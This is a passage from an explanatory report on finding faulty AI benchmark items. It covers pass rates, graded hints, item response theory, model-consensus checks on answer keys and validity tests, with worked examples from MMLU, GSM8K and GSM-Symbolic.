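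The best model had passed 80.3% of those 731 tasks. If 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed all the sound ones. This is possible because some tests accepted incomplete fixes and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the tasks are sound.

### Why the pass rate can't identify the fault

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also studied 555 submissions to Terminal-Bench 3 that were closed without being accepted. They used a language model to assign each submission one main reason for rejection, based on the review discussions. The table shows how often agents passed the tasks in ordinary attempts.

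| Main reason for rejection | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|
| Not difficult enough | 0.64 |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 0.45 |
| Checker that agents could defeat | 0.41 |
| Broken, or inconsistent between runs | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous or missing information | 0.17 |
| Too hard, or checker tied too closely to one solution | 0.10 |

The pass rate identifies many of the easy tasks. But ambiguous tasks and broken tasks have nearly the same low average pass rate, which is close to the average for tasks that reviewers considered too hard or too closely tied to one solution. This third group includes both difficult tasks and tasks that are checked unfairly.

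For example, suppose an agent can do the work in one task 17% of the time. In a second task, it can do the work 34% of the time but then has to guess which of two file layouts the checker expects. It will pass each task 17% of the time, although the second requires less skill. Stating the layout would raise its pass rate on the second task to 34%.

Agents had attempted 349 of the rejected tasks, and about 42% of those had a pass rate of 0.2 or lower. Accepting every task with a pass rate that low would have let in nearly 150 submissions that reviewers rejected. The reasons for rejection are less certain than the pass rates, because only one model assigned them and many submissions had several faults.

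### Measuring how much work a success takes

The number of output tokens used in a successful attempt gives some information about a task that its pass rate does not. For each of 346 tasks that agents had passed at least once, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found the successful attempt that used the fewest output tokens. The median for these attempts was 24,829 tokens on the 217 tasks with lower pass rates and 12,388 on the 129 with higher ones.

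The AUC, a measure of the difference between the groups, was 0.750, meaning that a randomly chosen task from the harder group has a 75% chance of needing more tokens than one from the easier group. If the groups did not differ, the chance would be 50%.

Part of the gap may come from comparing the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens, because an easier task has more successes to choose from. Suppose successful attempts on every task use between 10,000 and 40,000 tokens, evenly spread. The lowest token count would average 25,000 for a task with one success and 13,000 for a task with nine, even though the tasks need the same amount of work. Comparing the median successful attempt would largely avoid this problem.

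Token counts also depend on how much a model writes, which tools it has and how often it retries. More importantly, they can't separate hard tasks from faulty ones here, because Lue Chee Lip and colleagues had removed tasks with broken reference solutions or suspicious checkers from both groups. The measure is also undefined for the 125 tasks that no system completed.

### Giving agents graded hints

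Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose, but haven't run, an experiment that could reveal more about those 125 tasks. Evaluators would write a series of increasingly detailed hints in advance and give them to the same model over repeated attempts. Everything else, including the task, tools and time limit, would stay the same. The experiment extends Bercovich's check of adding a disputed fact to the instructions. If the model succeeded only with extensive guidance, it had probably lacked more than a single fact.

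Other researchers have tested single hints. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent has to get lamps made in a simulation. A hint about where to buy parts, who can wire them and which stands work raised one model's average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial. Finding suppliers is a reasonable part of that job, so the jump doesn't show that the original task was faulty. The same jump would suggest a fault if the hint revealed a file layout that only the task's author could know.

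A hint can also make little difference. *ResearchGym* (2026), which asks agents to do AI research, gave an agent the main idea of a successful published method. On one task, the agent scored 0.89 with this hint, while the best run without it scored 0.90. This suggests that the agent's main problem was carrying out the idea, but it was only one run, and the agent ran out of time after 5 of 10 sub-tasks.

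More detailed hints don't always help more. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave models progressively longer parts of a worked line of reasoning. On 68% to 75% of the problems, a model could succeed with one amount of help and fail with more. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), hints about a database task made one model do worse, because it began capitalising values wrongly and stopped checking them against the database. Evaluators therefore need to test every level of help repeatedly, rather than stop at the first hint that works.

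They should also avoid fitting the hints to the test. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) wrote one hint after seeing how a successful model had approached its test tasks. It then generated new tasks and specified in advance what result would count as evidence that the hint had an effect.

Makers can also test the checker with a very detailed hint, and Bercovich suggests temporarily telling the agent which method to use. If the agent still fails, the makers should examine the checker more closely. If it passes, the checker accepts that method but may still reject others. As with answer keys, the makers need independent solvers to find out whether it does.

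## Finding faulty questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers

Anyone who has tested several models on a benchmark already has a table of which questions each model got right. Some faulty questions stand out in that table because weak models answer them correctly and strong models don't. A few statistics from educational testing can flag these questions for review.

### Pass rate and discrimination

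As with coding tasks, an item's pass rate (here the share of models that get it right) isn't enough alone to distinguish a hard item from a faulty one, because it also matters which models pass. An item's discrimination is a measure of how well success on it separates stronger models from weaker ones.

Suppose six models, A to F, have taken an arithmetic benchmark. This invented table shows each model's results on four items (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and its score on the rest of the benchmark.

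| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Pass rate | Top three minus bottom three | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the benchmark | 95% | 90% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 40% | | | |
| Easy item | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Medium item | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Hard item | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Suspect item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% | −0.67 | −0.87 |

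The hard item and the suspect item have the same pass rate but opposite discrimination. Two of the three strongest models and none of the three weakest pass the hard item, so its discrimination is 2/3 − 0 = 0.67. None of the three strongest and two of the three weakest pass the suspect item, so its discrimination is 0 − 2/3 = −0.67. An answer key that contains the result of a common mistake would produce this negative value, because weak models that make the mistake would be marked right and strong models that solve the problem would be marked wrong.

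The last column is the correlation between a model's result on the item and its score on the rest of the benchmark. Test designers call this the item-total correlation, or more specifically the item-rest correlation, because the total leaves out the item. A common rule of thumb is to recheck any item below 0.2.

Six models are too few for a real audit. If two of the six pass an item by luck, there is a 1 in 15 chance that they are the two weakest. Among 300 such items, about 20 would therefore show the same pattern as the suspect item, with only the two weakest models passing.

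Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, calculated item-rest correlations for 567 MMLU items using 66 older models, and for 1,000 MMLU-Pro items using 72 newer ones. Far fewer of the MMLU-Pro items had low or negative correlations. This favours the harder version, although some poor items survived its expert review. Part of the improvement may come from the change of models, since the correlations depend on how much the tested models differ in ability.

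### Item response theory

Adding ten strong models to the table would raise most of the pass rates, although the items would be the same. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together, on one scale. The one-parameter version is the Rasch model, which Li and colleagues used to train RIDE:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

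P is the probability of a right answer, and the formula assumes that every item separates strong from weak models equally well. The two-parameter version drops that assumption by giving each item its own discrimination, *a*:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty))

| Discrimination *a* | Model one unit below the difficulty | Model one unit above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
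| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 73% | 27% |

An item with *a* near zero reveals nothing about ability, and one with a negative *a* behaves like the suspect item.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a version with four parameters:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty))

Here *c* is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right, for example by guessing, and *d* is the chance that a very strong one does. A low *d* suggests that the item may be faulty, because even the best models rarely match the answer key.

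Estimating more parameters takes more data. Zhou, Huang and colleagues estimated four parameters for each item from only about 12 right-or-wrong results, one from each of 12 models. The estimates changed little when they used only some of the items, but they used the same 12 models each time, so this check doesn't show how much the estimates would change with other models.

### "Fantastic Bugs" and the assumption of one ability

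AI researchers usually sum up a model's results in one average score. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, work out what has to be true for that to make sense:

1. If the average contains everything that the results reveal about a model's ability, there is only one ability behind the answers, and the one-parameter formula holds.
2. Under that formula, a more able model has a better chance on every item.
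3. Success on one item should therefore go together with success on every other item and with the total score. None of these correlations should be negative.
4. If an item has negative correlations, something is wrong with the item or with the assumption.

They use three statistics to look for such items. The first is the item-total correlation. The second is the item's average tetrachoric correlation with all the other items, which treats each right or wrong answer as reflecting a hidden continuous score. The third is a scalability coefficient, which compares how strongly the item is associated with the other items to what would be expected by chance.

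Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models for each. Reviewers, most of them specialists such as doctors and a native Thai speaker, then inspected the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method was most accurate, 84% of those questions had real flaws. Stanford HAI's report also gives the 84% figure, which is the highest of the nine results, not their average.

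One flawed item in AIR-Bench, a safety test, asks for a scheming character who is "a South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. The item is meant to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype, but models that didn't recognize the slang wrote harmless stories about birds and did better.

Revising GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. The most likely reason is that the original grading was faulty. For one question, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00", although the question gave prices in that form. Truong and colleagues found about 30 faulty questions among the first 100, and about 28 of those had grading faults.

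None of the three statistics flagged all the faulty questions that an earlier human review of GSM8K had found, and each flagged a somewhat different set. An expert guided by the statistics found 16 faulty questions that the earlier review had missed.

Because these statistics assume that a benchmark measures one ability, they can also make sound items look faulty. If a benchmark is mostly algebra with a little geometry, and the models that are good at algebra happen to be poor at geometry, the geometry items will correlate negatively with the algebra items. Deleting them would make the benchmark more consistent, but it would no longer cover geometry. Someone who knows what the benchmark is supposed to cover therefore needs to review the flagged items.

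### Land and Bikel's audit

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses results from 114 models on 20,986 items. Most of the items come from preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses to a request. The rest are multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science.

The method first estimates each model's ability from the items that fit the overall ranking of the models. It then fits the four-parameter curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling, *d*, set to 1, so that very strong models always match the answer key, and once with *d* set to 0, so that they never do. An item is suspect if the curve with a ceiling of 0 fits the actual results better.

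The method flagged 874 items. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 judge the answer keys after reading models' arguments for and against them. It judged the key to be wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious items with a clear verdict. It also judged that 81% of all 874 flagged items had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

Land and Bikel point out that GPT-5.4's labels aren't independent evidence, because GPT-5.4 is a strong model and the method looks for items on which strong models reject the key. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models barely changed the results, but the remaining models could still share its mistakes. Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a key when neither response was clearly better.

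Benchmark makers had copied many of the errors from earlier benchmarks. In one problem, a hawk drops its prey, and the solver has to calculate the length of the prey's curved path to the ground. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the answer key changed to 198.7 metres when the problem became a ten-option question in MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench, one of the preference benchmarks, then copied the wrong key.

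Another group of errors came from an attempt to make a benchmark harder. RM-Bench tests whether models prefer a good response to a flawed one. In its hard version, the good response is short and the flawed one is long and neatly formatted, so a model that judges by appearance will choose the wrong one. Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of the hard chat items, compared with 15% of the easy ones. Often the makers had shortened the good response so much that it was no longer good. For one programming request, the supposedly better response only restated the task in a sentence, while the supposedly worse one contained a working program. In mathematics, where a short answer can still be complete, the method flagged only 3% of the hard items.

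Wrong keys can also help identify models that may have learned a benchmark's answers. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score responses, agreed with 78% of the keys that the method flagged in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmarks' data in training, though Land and Bikel couldn't check this.

### How many models an audit needs

Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with fewer models that covered about the same range of ability. The table shows how many of the 100 most suspicious items had wrong keys, again according to GPT-5.4 and leaving out items with no single best answer. The last column shows the results of a much simpler method, which ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key.

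| Models | IRT method | Counting the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 models or fewer, a benchmark maker gains nothing from the more complicated method. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because their precision also improved with more models and more developers. That is a lot to ask of someone who wants to check a small benchmark before release.

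The number of models can also be misleading, because ten versions of one model that make the same mistakes provide little more information than one version. Land and Bikel left out models whose results were too similar, but they say the effective number of models was still below 114.

### When models agree on a different answer

Multiple-choice results show which option each model chose, as well as whether it was marked right. Models that don't know the answer will often choose different options, so if they all choose the same option and it is marked wrong, the answer key may be wrong.

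Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used this signal in a December 2026 preprint. As EconoTimes reports in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option, which differed from the answer key.

The answer key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different answer for the second. In one question, someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer key gives a fall in both net exports and GDP. The models all correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, since the purchase raises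 consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a partial review of the benchmark in which experts had already corrected 34 of the 63 wrong keys. The other 29 errors were new. But MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the questions that Yue and Vance used, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them, so requiring unanimity missed 60% of the known errors. If it missed the same share among the questions that MMLU-Redux hadn't covered, those questions would contain about 70 errors, including the 29 new ones.

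Weaker agreement is a less reliable sign of a faulty question. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 12 models took a medical test, and all of them were marked wrong on 94 questions where at least eight chose the same option. An audit by Claude Opus 5.5, with a second reviewer instructed to defend the answer key, found fault with 59 of the 94 (63%). No doctor had yet reviewed those verdicts.

### When models share a mistake

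As with independent solvers, agreement among models is good evidence of a wrong answer key only if the models rarely make the same mistake. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) argues that models often make the same mistakes because developers train them on overlapping text and for similar goals. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on questions about images. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Randomly pairing answers from different questions would give 26% to 27%. If the key is wrong, two models that both choose the true answer are both marked wrong. This explains some of the agreement, but probably not most of it.

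As questions get harder, models share more mistakes, so their unanimous rejection of an answer key is weaker evidence that the key is wrong. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's questions have wrong keys. If the models all agree on the right answer to 40% of those questions and all make the same mistake on 0.1% of the sound ones, then 89% of the questions on which they unanimously reject the key have a wrong key. If the questions are much harder, and those rates change to 20% and 5%, the share falls to 8%.

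The numbers above are invented, but *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports a similar contrast in medicine. When a system's eight candidate answers to a question were all the same, that answer disagreed with the key 13% to 22% of the time on three ordinary tests and 79% of the time on MedXpertQA, a much harder test. Some of those keys may be wrong, but it's unlikely that most are. So Yue and Vance's success on MMLU, which is easy for current models, doesn't show how well the same check would work on a new and harder version.

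Tempting distractors can mislead the IRT methods in the same way. Land and Bikel assumed the keys were right for 165 items from GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, but their method flagged 6 of them. On those 6 items, weak models guessed more or less at random, so some models matched the key, while strong models mostly chose the same plausible distractor. This pattern can come from either a wrong key or a good question that no model can solve yet.

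### Questions that every model fails

A question's discrimination is undefined if every model fails it or every model passes it, because there are no two groups to compare. Benchmark makers who keep only the questions that models fail will have many that every model fails, and faulty questions are concentrated among these.

Reviewers have to look at these items directly. In preference benchmarks, where the requests are mostly easy, Land and Bikel found 27 that every model except the specialised scoring models had failed. They judged that 22 had a wrong key and that neither response was clearly better in the other five, so none was a sound but difficult item. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a different result for MMLU-Pro, where all 37 models tested failed the same 160 questions and most of the keys were right. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the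 same option that the key marked wrong, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

People's answers can also provide the missing pattern. VQA v2, a set of questions about images, records ten people's answers to each question. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) counts a question as disputed if at most three of the ten gave the official answer. Of all questions, 13% are disputed, compared with 53% of the questions that every model fails. For one disputed question, the official answer was "dissecting worm", which two people had given.

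### A demand that every new question shares

All these methods look for questions whose pattern of right and wrong answers differs from the rest, so they can't find a problem that every new question shares. Rewriting a whole benchmark with one prompt or template can easily introduce such a problem.

Suppose the makers of the arithmetic benchmark replace every question with a "backwards" version that makes the model spell its answer in reverse. The six models from the first table differ in how well they reverse answers. A model's new score is its old score multiplied by its success rate at reversing.

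| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old benchmark | 95% | 90% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 40% |
| Success at reversing | 30% | 90% | 50% | 95% | 40% | 80% |
| New benchmark | 29% | 81% | 40% | 62% | 20% | 32% |

A new item that only B and D pass would look excellent because its correlation with the scores on the new benchmark is 0.92, but its correlation with the old scores is only 0.26. The makers would notice the problem only if they compared the new items with the old ones.

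A multidimensional IRT model, which allows for more than one ability, shows why this happens. With two abilities, the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁ × arithmetic + a₂ × reversing − difficulty))

If a₁ and a₂ are both 1 for every new item, only the sum of the two abilities affects the results. A one-ability model then fits the new benchmark perfectly, and what it calls ability is arithmetic plus reversing. A model with an arithmetic ability of 2 and a reversing ability of −1 does exactly as well as one with 0 and 1. On an old item of difficulty 1, where a₂ is 0, the first has a 73% chance and the second 27%. (The formula is a simplification, since it lets skill at reversing make up for poor arithmetic.)

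Benchmark makers who still have the old items can run the same models on both versions and analyse the results together. If two ability scores per model predict withheld answers clearly better than one, and the second score matters only for the new items, the rewriting has probably added a demand. If the second score matters only for the old items, some models may have memorised them. This analysis works only if the old items still distinguish between the models. If every model scores 98% on the old version, there is too little variation to compare with the new one.

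Jiang and colleagues used a related method, factor analysis, on a test of simple deduction. In one question, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, so Emily is afraid of mice. The 1,000 questions fell into three clusters, which largely matched the animal in the answer. The models' results therefore depended on which animals they tended to name as well as on deduction. The analysis could reveal this because the answers varied; if every answer had been "mouse", the questions might have formed only one cluster.

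Another approach is to test for differential item functioning, which occurs when equally able test-takers from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. Educational testers use it to find questions that are unfair to, for example, one sex or language group. For AI models, the groups could be models from different developers, or models with and without training in strict output formats. In this invented example, a benchmark's makers match 40 models by their scores on the old questions and compare how two groups do on one new question.

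| Score on the old items | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| 60–79% | 5 of 10 pass | 2 of 10 pass |
| 80–100% | 8 of 10 pass | 5 of 10 pass |

At both levels, the odds of passing are four times as high in group X (5 to 5 versus 2 to 8, and 8 to 2 versus 5 to 5). With only 40 models, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so a gap on a single item is weak evidence. A similar gap on most of the new items would suggest that those items share a demand.

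The makers have to match the models by their scores on the old benchmark. Every item on the new benchmark includes the extra demand, so matching by new scores would pair models that are good at arithmetic but bad at reversing words with models that are weaker at arithmetic but reverse words well. The difference between the groups can then disappear. The makers also have to choose groups that differ in the extra skill, so they need some idea of what that skill might be. Even then, a gap could come from the intended skill. If the new items need more steps of arithmetic, and group X is better at long calculations than the models it is matched with, the test will flag those items too.

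## Testing whether the old and new versions measure the same skill

Makers of harder benchmarks usually argue that the new version measures the same skill by showing that it ranks models in the same order as the old one. In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) had language models write new multiple-choice questions from a few Wikipedia pages on each of seven MMLU subjects. The eight models that took both versions scored about 8 points lower on the new questions on average, but their average scores put them in exactly the same order (a rank correlation of 1.00). Shashidhar and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the new tests are valid.

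### Why a matching ranking proves little

The eight models range from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to Qwen2.5 72B, which is newer and about ten times larger. Larger and newer models tend to do better on almost any test, so a test of some other skill could easily rank these eight the same way.

As an example, the table shows rank correlations between the old and new tests in two of the subjects, calculated from the published scores.

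| | New astronomy test | New international law test |
|---|---|---|
| Old astronomy test | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Old international law test | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The new law test ranks the models exactly as the old astronomy test does, and agrees slightly less well with the old law test. Nobody would conclude that the law questions measure astronomy. (The new astronomy test has only 71 questions, so chance probably explains much of its lower agreement.)

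The perfect match between the averages is also partly due to luck. On the new questions, the models in second, third and fourth place are within 0.6 points of each other, while each average has a standard error of about 1 point. A slightly different set of questions could have changed their order.

A ranking also doesn't show how the difficulty changed. The new questions were 36 points harder in social science and 28 points harder in world religions, but slightly easier on average in the other five subjects. The seven best models all scored between 46% and 52% on the new social science questions, compared with 80% to 92% on the old ones. If many of the new questions had wrong answer keys or made sense only next to the source article, scores could bunch together like this and the models would still rank in roughly the right order.

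### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have long asked for two kinds of evidence that a test measures what its makers intend. Convergent evidence is high agreement with other tests of the same skill, and discriminant evidence is lower agreement with tests of different skills. For example, a new depression questionnaire should agree closely with a clinical interview about depression and less closely with an anxiety questionnaire. The comparison with the anxiety questionnaire matters because some people tick high numbers on everything, which can make two questionnaires agree even if they measure different things.

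If the old and new versions of a benchmark rank models in the same order, that is only convergent evidence, which shows that tests meant to measure the same skill agree. Discriminant evidence would show that they agree less with tests of other skills. For example, models that take both versions of an arithmetic benchmark could also take a vocabulary test in the same format. If both versions measure arithmetic, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with the vocabulary scores.

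Because general ability raises all three scores, the makers should also work out how much agreement is left without it. The partial correlation does this:

partial = (r_on − r_ov × r_nv) / √((1 − r_ov²)(1 − r_nv²))

Here r_on is the correlation between the old and new arithmetic scores, r_ov is the correlation between old arithmetic and vocabulary, and r_nv is the correlation between new arithmetic and vocabulary. Suppose r_ov and r_nv are both 0.90. General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 between the two arithmetic tests. If r_on is 0.81, the partial correlation is zero, and the makers have no evidence that the tests share anything more specific than general ability. If r_on is 0.95, the partial correlation is 0.74, which is much better evidence of a shared skill.

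Makers can get a similar result by choosing models that are about equally strong overall but good at different things. If the models that were unusually good at the old arithmetic questions are also unusually good at the new ones, general ability can't be the reason. The joint analysis of old and new items described in the previous section uses the same idea in more detail. All these methods work poorly once the old test is saturated.

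Even good discriminant evidence doesn't explain why scores dropped. The two versions can measure mostly the same skill while the new one also has errors in its answer key or requires a little of another skill, such as spelling words backwards.

### The matched comparison

A more direct approach is to run the same models on several versions of the same questions, each of which changes one thing. In this invented example, a model takes four versions of an arithmetic benchmark:

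- It scores 90% on the original.
- It scores 86% on a neutral rewrite, with new wording, names and numbers.
- It scores 60% on the harder version.
- It scores 70% on the harder version after reviewers have repaired or removed the faulty items.

The score fell by 30 points from the original to the harder version. The other two scores help to divide up the fall.

| Comparison | Difference | Likely cause |
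|---|---|---|
| Original and neutral rewrite | 4 points | New wording, including the loss of memorised answers |
| Harder version before and after repair | 10 points | Faulty items |
| Neutral rewrite and repaired harder version | 16 points | Still to be explained |

This calculation assumes that the effects add up, so that rewording lowers the model's score by 4 points on hard questions as well as on easy ones. The drop on hard questions may be larger. In item response theory, an obstacle usually takes a fixed amount off the log-odds of success, which lowers accuracy less when a model is nearly always right. On that assumption, rewording that lowers a score of 90% to 86% would lower a score of 77% to 70%. Rewording would then account for about 7 of the 30 points, leaving about 13 to be explained instead of 16.

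Removing faulty items can also distort the comparison. If 14 of the harder version's 100 items were faulty and the model failed them all, removing them would raise its score from 60% to about 70%, but the original and the neutral rewrite would still include their versions of those 14 questions. The makers should score every version on the same remaining questions.

By the simple calculation, the extra arithmetic could explain at most the last 16 points of the drop. Another skill could also explain all 16. If the harder version asked for every answer to be spelled backwards, the model could lose 16 points even if the items had no faults. The makers therefore need to test any added demand separately, for example by asking the model to spell number words backwards without doing any arithmetic.

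*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used controls of this kind. In its main problem, Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the solver must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. Other problems began the same way but asked, for example, how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are. Models solved these reliably, so their difficulty with the main problem did not come from adding small numbers or reading about a family.

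Their results also show why benchmark makers should try more than one neutral rewrite. They wrote four versions of the main problem that differed only in the numbers, all 7 or less, and ran each one 60 times on a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model was nearly always right on one version and nearly always wrong on another. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did better overall, but their success still depended on the numbers in related problems. Such swings will partly cancel out over hundreds of questions, but in a set of 30 they could produce a drop that looks like a real effect.

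### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built a real series of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*, using GSM8K's grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They then made some harder by adding one or two clauses that the solver has to use. One problem asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. The first added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which changes the answer to $24. The second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which changes it to $18.

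The last set, GSM-NoOp, uses the basic templates again, with an added clause that sounds relevant but should make no difference to the answer. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 25 models tested.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
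| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models probably don't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Each part of the table is relevant to this conclusion in a different way.

New names and numbers should make no difference to a solver who understands the problem, so this set was meant to be a neutral rewrite. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals than they did on average on the new versions, perhaps because they had memorised some originals. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, and if those happened to have easy numbers, every model would score higher on them.

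Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the original numbers were easier, because the new versions contain systematically larger ones. They reran 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that doesn't treat 50 versions of one question as 50 separate questions. Only 8 models showed a significant change, and the larger numbers explained half of those cases. For 5 of the 8, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

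With only 100 originals, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a true drop of 5 points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that two of the models were almost perfect at plain addition with numbers of up to four digits. Still, the supposedly neutral version was not quite neutral, and the drop on it is weak evidence that models can't reason.

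The added clauses are the best example here of difficulty that comes from the intended skill, because they require more arithmetic and planning. The weaker models lost a lot of accuracy on these questions, while o1-preview lost very little. As with RIDE, a drop on harder questions doesn't show that the models imitate instead of reasoning.

### Does an irrelevant clause test mathematics?

Adding an irrelevant clause had the largest effect. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

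Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the errors to a failure to understand mathematical concepts. They argue that a solver who understands what subtraction is for would not subtract the small kiwis. On this view, deciding which numbers matter is a central part of solving a word problem.

Models' errors on rewritten questions could reflect trouble with reading. *DIMSUM* (2025) gave models a description of how the clauses in each problem relate, and this greatly improved their results on changed versions of GSM8K problems. A large Llama model wrote the descriptions, so the smaller models were also getting help from a stronger one.

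It's also possible that the models were guessing what the asker wanted. School problems and most people rarely mention a number for no reason. In one GSM-NoOp problem, buyers plan to give away three of their 10 loaves and two of their 10 muffins, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think the asker mentioned it because it should count. *DIMSUM* makes a related complaint about an older set of problems with irrelevant information, where a brother's shoe size appears in a story about a bank account and makes the text awkward or even incoherent.

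If models were only guessing at the asker's intention, examples should help. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved problems whose solutions ignored an irrelevant clause. Llama 3 8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. That counts against the guessing explanation, at least for these models, but both are small and may learn poorly from examples.

Qu and Gomes (2026) ran a matched comparison in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Because the GSM-NoOp problems were never released, they wrote their own tempting but irrelevant clauses with help from Claude Opus 4.7. They also wrote harmless clauses of similar length, some containing the same number as the tempting clause.

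| Version | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| With a harmless clause, no number | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| With a harmless clause, same number | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| With one more necessary clause | 91.2% | 76.1% |
| With a tempting irrelevant clause | 78.0% | 55.6% |

The tempting clause lowered Llama's score by 17 points. About 1 of those points comes from the extra text, about 4 from the presence of a stray number, and the other 12 from what the clause means. For Gemma, the corresponding figures are 0, 7 and 23 points.

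Gemma 2 9B scored 55.6% with these irrelevant clauses but only 22.3% on the original GSM-NoOp. The prompts differed, since Mirzadeh and colleagues normally showed the model eight ordinary solved problems first. So did the clauses, and some of the originals may have been more disputable. Either way, the size of the drop depends heavily on how the makers write and present the irrelevant clause.

Qu and Gomes also looked for where in Llama the error arises. They took the model's internal state on a problem with a harmless clause and copied it, one layer at a time, into the model's run on the same problem with a tempting clause. This restored the right answer only up to the layers where, by their analysis, the model settles on which operations to use. When they doubled the output of 134 components in those layers, the model solved 51% of the problems it had failed. When they instead doubled the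 output of a similar number of random components elsewhere, it solved 19%.

This suggests that the model reads the story and calculates correctly but chooses the wrong operations. Choosing operations is part of solving word problems, but someone who thought the asker wanted the small kiwis left out would also plan to subtract them, so the finding also fits the guessing explanation. Testing people on the same problems would help, particularly if the testers asked those who subtracted the kiwis why.

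The ranking check does not reveal this dispute. Across 20 of the models, the rank correlation between scores with and without the irrelevant clause is 0.96, calculated from the published table. (The 20 exclude five base models whose results largely repeat those of their tuned versions.) Benchmark makers who relied on rankings would have concluded that GSM-NoOp measures the same skill as the original.

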